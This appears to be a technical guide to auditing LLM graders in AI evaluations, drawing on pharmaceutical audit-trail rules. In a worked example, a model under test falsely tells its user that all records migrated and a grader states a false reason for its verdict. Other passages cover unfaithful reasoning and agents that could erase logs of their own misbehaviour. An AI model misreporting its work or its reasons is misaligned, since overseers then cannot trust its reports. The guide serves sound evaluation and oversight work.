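It helps to use labeled transcripts in a fixed order and never return one to an earlier stage. New transcripts start in a sealed set, which the evaluator opens only for an acceptance test or a bridging study. They then move to the monitoring set for the weekly checks, and once they are too familiar for that, staff can use them to improve the prompt. If the model is replaced once a year and each replacement requires 600 sealed transcripts, the labeling takes one person about 15 weeks a year.

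An evaluator can easily check whether reuse has made a validation set less reliable by comparing the grader's accuracy on old items with its accuracy on new items of the same kind. Suppose the grader gets 96 percent of 500 old items right but only 90 percent of 200 new ones, a gap of six percentage points (95 percent confidence interval about 1.5 to 10.5). The old items have probably leaked or influenced the grader's prompt, and the evaluator should use the 90 percent figure.

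## Audit trails and the reconstruction of a verdict

By the time anyone questions a verdict, the vendor may have retired the grader, and the engineer who ran it may have left. The evaluator then has to rely on whatever the pipeline recorded when the verdict was made. Drug regulators have detailed rules for such records. Most of these rules suit graders, although they were written mainly to address people altering data by hand.

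### Rules for electronic records

An operator who corrects a paper record crosses out the old value so that it stays readable, writes the new one beside it, and adds initials and a date. A database can overwrite the old value without keeping any record of it. Alstrup (2024), a Danish medicines inspector, presented three versions of one batch record (a factory's account of how it made a batch) and asked, "Why should we accept the electronic version?"

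eCFR's *Controls for closed systems*, a section of the US Part 11 rules, requires companies to use secure, computer-generated, time-stamped audit trails in which changes do not obscure earlier entries. Companies must keep the trail for at least as long as the record itself and let the FDA inspect and copy it. In the 2011 Annex 11, the European Commission only asks companies to consider an audit trail, based on a risk assessment. McDowall (2014), in *Comparison of FDA and EU Regulations for Audit Trails*, calls the US text explicit and the European one interpretive.

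The 2025 draft revision of Annex 11, from the European Commission and PIC/S, is more detailed than either:

| | Part 11 | Annex 11 (2011) | Draft revision (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier values | Must stay visible | Printouts can show whether batch-release data changed | The trail holds old and new values |
| Reason for a change | Not mentioned | Documented | The system asks for it |
| Switching off the trail | Not mentioned, but the trail must be secure | Not mentioned | Only an administrator with no part in the work can do it, and it creates an entry |
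| Review | FDA can review it | Regular | By people not involved in the work, normally before a batch's release |

Even the draft's audit trail covers only "all manual user interactions". Evaluators also need to log automatic events, such as a script regrading 500 transcripts overnight or a vendor's filter passing a request to a weaker model.

### ALCOA+

Regulators summarize good record-keeping as ALCOA: data should be attributable, legible, contemporaneous, original and accurate. The plus sign adds complete, consistent, enduring and available, which the drafters of the new Annex 11 consider implicit in the first five. A grading pipeline can fall short on every one of them:

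| Principle | How a pipeline can fall short |
|---|---|
| Attributable | Five colleagues share one account, so nobody can tell who started a run |
| Legible | The log contains the label "2" but not the rubric that defines it |
| Contemporaneous | The software saves results only at the end, so a canceled run leaves no trace |
| Original | The score survives but the grader's reply does not |
| Accurate | The log names the model that the evaluator requested, although a substitute answered |
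| Complete | Failed attempts are missing |
| Consistent | Two servers' clocks disagree, so a retry seems to come before the first attempt |
| Enduring | The only copy was in a vendor's tool that has shut down |
| Available | Only a former employee knows the password |

The draft revision of Annex 11 directly covers the first and third rows. It treats shared accounts that can change data as a violation of data integrity, and it calls for systems to record events as they happen.

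### Reconstruction, reproduction and explanation

People who ask for an "auditable" grader may want any of three things:

- Reconstruction establishes what happened: what the grader read, what it replied, and how the pipeline turned the reply into a score.
- Reproduction means running the grader again and getting the same verdict.
- Explanation means finding out why the grader reached that verdict.

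The draft's glossary defines an audit trail as a record that "allows reconstruction of the events", which covers reconstructing a verdict but not reproducing or explaining it. A good log makes reconstruction possible even if the grader no longer exists. Reproduction needs the same model, and may still fail because of the random variation described earlier. Explanation is harder still, because an evaluator with a frozen, deterministic grader could reproduce a verdict repeatedly without learning what caused it.

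### What to record for one verdict

In the data-migration session, the model under test told its user that all 400 records had arrived, although 12 had failed. Suppose the completion grader labeled this "no false claim", and a member of the release committee disputes the label six months later. This would be an adequate record:

| Item | Contents in this case |
|---|---|
| Input | The 41-page transcript exactly as the pipeline sent it, with its hash |
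| Instructions | The full prompt, including version 3 of the rubric |
| Grader | The dated model name, the model that actually answered, and all settings |
| Code | The versions of the pipeline and of the parser that reads the replies |
| Raw output | Both of the grader's replies, word for word |
| Parsed score | "No false claim" |
| Retries and errors | One retry, because the parser could not read the first reply |
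| Time and account | When the pipeline sent each request, and who started the run |
| Human override | None; otherwise the old label, the new label, the reviewer and the reason |
| Later use | The published rate that includes this verdict, and a link from the safety summary's sentence about migrations to message 88 |

A hash of the transcript changes if anyone alters the text, so it shows whether the archived copy is the one the grader read. The record needs the full prompt as well as its version number, because the version number won't show whether the code pasted in the wrong transcript. The reason for an override should be specific enough for someone else to check, such as "message 88 says that all records arrived, but 12 failed" rather than "corrected".

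Software can save all of this automatically. The FDA recommends system logs and audit trails over paper documents and screenshots, partly to reduce the burden on manufacturers. It also wants a record detailed enough to serve as a reference point if problems occur later.

### The disputed verdict with and without the record

The investigator first checks the hash. It matches, so the grader did receive the whole transcript, including the error message. The log contains two replies from the grader. The first was "false claim", but the parser rejected it because it lacked a closing bracket. The pipeline then queried the grader again, and it returned "no false claim", incorrectly stating that the model's final message had mentioned the failed records.

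The pipeline discarded a correct verdict because of a missing bracket. The investigator can now search for similar cases. Suppose 140 of the 10,000 transcripts needed a retry, and a person can see that the first reply contradicts the final label in 22 of them. A reviewer can read those 22 transcripts, and an engineer can fix the parser.

Next the investigator sends the original request to the grader ten more times and gets "false claim" seven times. The reruns don't reliably reproduce the published verdict, but the reconstruction doesn't require them to. The investigator still can't explain why the second reply differed from the first, except that the transcript is evidently a borderline case for this grader.

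Without the record, the investigator has only a row in a spreadsheet with the label "no false claim". Anyone who rereads the transcript can see that the label is wrong, but there are many possible causes:

- The pipeline may have cut off the transcript before the error message.
- A substitute model may have graded it.
- The rubric may have defined a false claim differently at the time.
- Somebody may have changed the label by hand.
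- The grader may simply have made a mistake.

Running the grader again doesn't help much, because a result of "false claim" today is compatible with all of these possible causes. Each cause would also have affected a different set of other transcripts. The evaluator can either correct this one label, leaving an unknown number of similar errors in place, or regrade all 10,000 transcripts, if they still exist.

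### What evaluation tools record

Existing tools save much of this material. According to Dubois and colleagues, an AI system's logs can include prompts, replies, tool calls, reasoning, timestamps and error codes, and sometimes the raw requests to a vendor. They recommend frameworks such as Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's open-source evaluation software, because these organize the logs in a suitable format from the start.

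Inspect stores verdicts in two places. An ordinary grader, which Inspect calls a scorer, scores every sample, and its scores go in the evaluation log. UK AISI's *Scanners* explains that a triage scanner's findings go in a separate folder next to the log, unless the evaluator has set the scanner up as a scorer. The separate folder lets people rescan old transcripts without changing the original log, but an auditor who receives only the log won't have the findings stored in that folder.

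Scanners often return a result only when they detect something. If a transcript has no result, the scanner may have read it and detected nothing, or it may have crashed or never received the transcript. An auditor therefore needs a list of every transcript that the scanner finished reading.

Evaluators can choose the scanning model in a configuration file, on the command line or through an environment variable (a setting on the computer that runs the scan). If they use an environment variable, the scanner's code alone won't show which model was used. People also tend to refine a scanner's prompt by running it repeatedly over the same logs. Evaluators should identify the scan behind each published figure, or readers can't tell whether it came from the final prompt or the one that gave the most favorable result.

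### Explanations in the draft Annex 22

Under Section 8 of the PIC/S draft Annex 22, which covers explanation, the system should record during testing which features of the data contributed to each decision, and approval of the test results should include a risk-based review of those features. This is meant to catch a model that gives right answers for bad reasons. For example, a heat map might show that the tablet inspector rejects tablets because of a shadow at the edge of the belt. The section could still change, since EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026), from a June meeting, give early 2027 as the planned publication date.

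SHAP, one of the methods PIC/S suggests, divides a decision among the features behind it. Suppose a small classifier gives the average tablet a rejection score of 0.10. A dark line alone raises the score to 0.60, a rough edge alone raises it to 0.30, and the two together raise it to 0.90. SHAP averages each feature's effect over every order in which the features could be added:

- The dark line adds 0.50 if it comes first and 0.60 if it comes second, an average of 0.55.
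- The rough edge adds 0.20 if it comes first and 0.30 if it comes second, an average of 0.25.

The two contributions add up to 0.80, the difference between 0.10 and 0.90. LIME, another suggested method, fits a simple model that approximates the complicated one near a single case.

A review of features might have caught the error that Pharmaceutical Online describes in a tool for rating manufacturing problems. A reviewer who saw how much the ratings depended on words such as "sterile" could have asked about factories that never use them. The company now requires a formal change and an assessment before it uses the tool at a site whose data was not used in training.

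These methods suit graders less well. Twenty features have about a million combinations, and a long transcript has tens of thousands of words, so the software has to estimate the contributions from a sample of combinations or treat whole passages as single features. The result may also explain little. If the word "error" raised the chance of a "false claim" verdict, the grader may have compared the error with the model's final message, or it may have reacted only to the word.

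Changing the transcript and grading it again is more informative. An evaluator could replace the error message with a success message, so that the claim of completion becomes true, and run the grader ten times. If it still returns "false claim" in nine of the ten runs, its verdict didn't depend on the error. These tests are slow, but a few dozen during acceptance would serve much the same purpose as the review in section 8.

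### How far to trust a grader's stated reasons

Graders can also give reasons in plain English, which is much more convenient. Drapeau regards such explanations as rationales after the fact. This is literally true when a grader states its verdict first, because words written afterward can't have influenced the verdict. Reasons given before the verdict can influence it, but they may leave out what mattered most.

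In a 2023 experiment by Turpin and colleagues (cited by Dubois and colleagues), models were given example questions whose correct answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often, even when it was wrong, but their written reasoning almost never mentioned the pattern. Those models are long obsolete, but in the Canadian study, the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash called the Hindi response unsafe and gave missing warnings as its reason. It had accepted the English original, which also lacked them, so the missing warnings can't be the whole explanation.

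One odd verdict doesn't establish how often a grader's stated reasons omit the cause of its verdict, and the rate probably varies from grader to grader. An evaluator can measure it by adding something irrelevant that is known to influence graders, such as an apology, to 200 dangerous answers. The evaluator should first regrade the unaltered answers to see how many verdicts change by chance. If adding the apology changes 30 verdicts from harmful to harmless, and only three of the stated reasons mention it, then 90% of the reasons omit the likely cause.

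Stated reasons are still worth keeping, because people can check them against the transcript. In the disputed case, the grader gave a false reason for its second verdict, and anyone who read the model's final message would have noticed. Reasons can also point a reader to the relevant part of a long transcript. If they show that a grader counted partial success as a completed task in some transcripts and as a failure in others, the rubric probably needs a clearer definition.

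### Selective reruns and discarded results

A laboratory could repeat a failed test until it passes and report only the last result, so the draft revision of Annex 11 lists "repetition of activities" among the things audit trail reviewers should look for.

In AI evaluations, selective reruns can lower the reported rate of misbehavior without any dishonesty. Suppose a model under test misbehaves in 40 of 1,000 sessions, a rate of 4 percent. The simulated database timed out in 500 sessions, including 20 of the 40 bad ones. An engineer blames the timeouts and reruns those 20. The model misbehaves in only four of the reruns, so the reported rate falls to 2.4 percent. If the timeouts made no difference, rerunning all 500 affected sessions would have produced about 20 bad ones, and the rate would have stayed near 4 percent.

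Each step looks reasonable, since the timeouts were real and the engineer gave a truthful reason for each rerun. The problem appears only when a reviewer searches the whole log for timeouts and finds 480 affected sessions that nobody reran. To allow such searches, the draft requires sortable, searchable data and rejects "flat and locked files". The reviewer should be someone other than the engineer and finish before the release decision.

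Evaluators can rerun sessions if they decide in advance which faults justify a rerun, rerun every session with such a fault regardless of its outcome, and keep both the original and new results.

Researchers should also keep the originals of results they exclude. When Dubois and colleagues left incomplete runs out of their refusal study, they copied the remaining transcripts from a larger archive, so they didn't have to delete the originals. A report should also give the number of excluded runs for each model and the reasons. If 2 percent of one model's runs are excluded and 15 percent of another's, a comparison between the two may be unfair.

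An audit trail can't reveal a run that never entered it, such as a trial on somebody's laptop. If every run is numbered before it starts, a missing one leaves a gap. The vendor's invoice is another check. If the log contains 10,000 requests and the vendor charged for 10,600, someone should be able to account for the other 600.

### Protecting the log

The draft's rule that only an uninvolved administrator may switch off an audit trail is difficult for a team of three to follow. An easier protection is to include in each log entry the hash of the entry before it, so that anyone who alters an old entry has to recompute all the later hashes to hide the change. If the team also sends the latest hash to an outside partner every night, the recomputed hashes won't match the partner's copy. These measures can reveal later changes to an entry, but they don't show that it was true when it was written.

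Agents should not be able to alter the logs of their actions, because they might erase evidence of their own misbehavior.

### Hazardous and personal content

A complete log can be dangerous. The record of a biology evaluation may contain a model's most harmful answers, and conversations with real users may contain names and medical details. Dubois and colleagues advise evaluators to filter out sensitive and personal information when they prepare transcripts for analysis. The draft revision of Annex 11, by contrast, requires companies to protect archived data from deletion and changes throughout the retention period.

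Storing the records separately resolves part of this conflict. The settings, scores, times and hashes can go into a log that the whole team can read, while the transcripts and raw replies stay encrypted and only a few named people can open them. An outside auditor could read a random sample of transcripts on the evaluator's premises and use the hashes to confirm that nobody had edited them. If the pipeline removes names before grading, the redacted transcript is the one to keep for audits, because that is what the grader read.

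If the evaluator has to delete a transcript, for example because a user has a legal right to demand it, the log should keep the verdict and record who deleted the text, when and why. An auditor will not be able to reconstruct the verdict in full, but can tell a justified deletion from a missing file. Keeping the hash of a 41-page transcript is usually harmless, but the hash of a short entry, such as a phone number, can reveal its contents. An ordinary computer can hash all ten billion ten-digit numbers within hours and find the one that matches. For short entries, the evaluator should use a keyed hash, which nobody can test guesses against without the secret key, or delete the hash as well.
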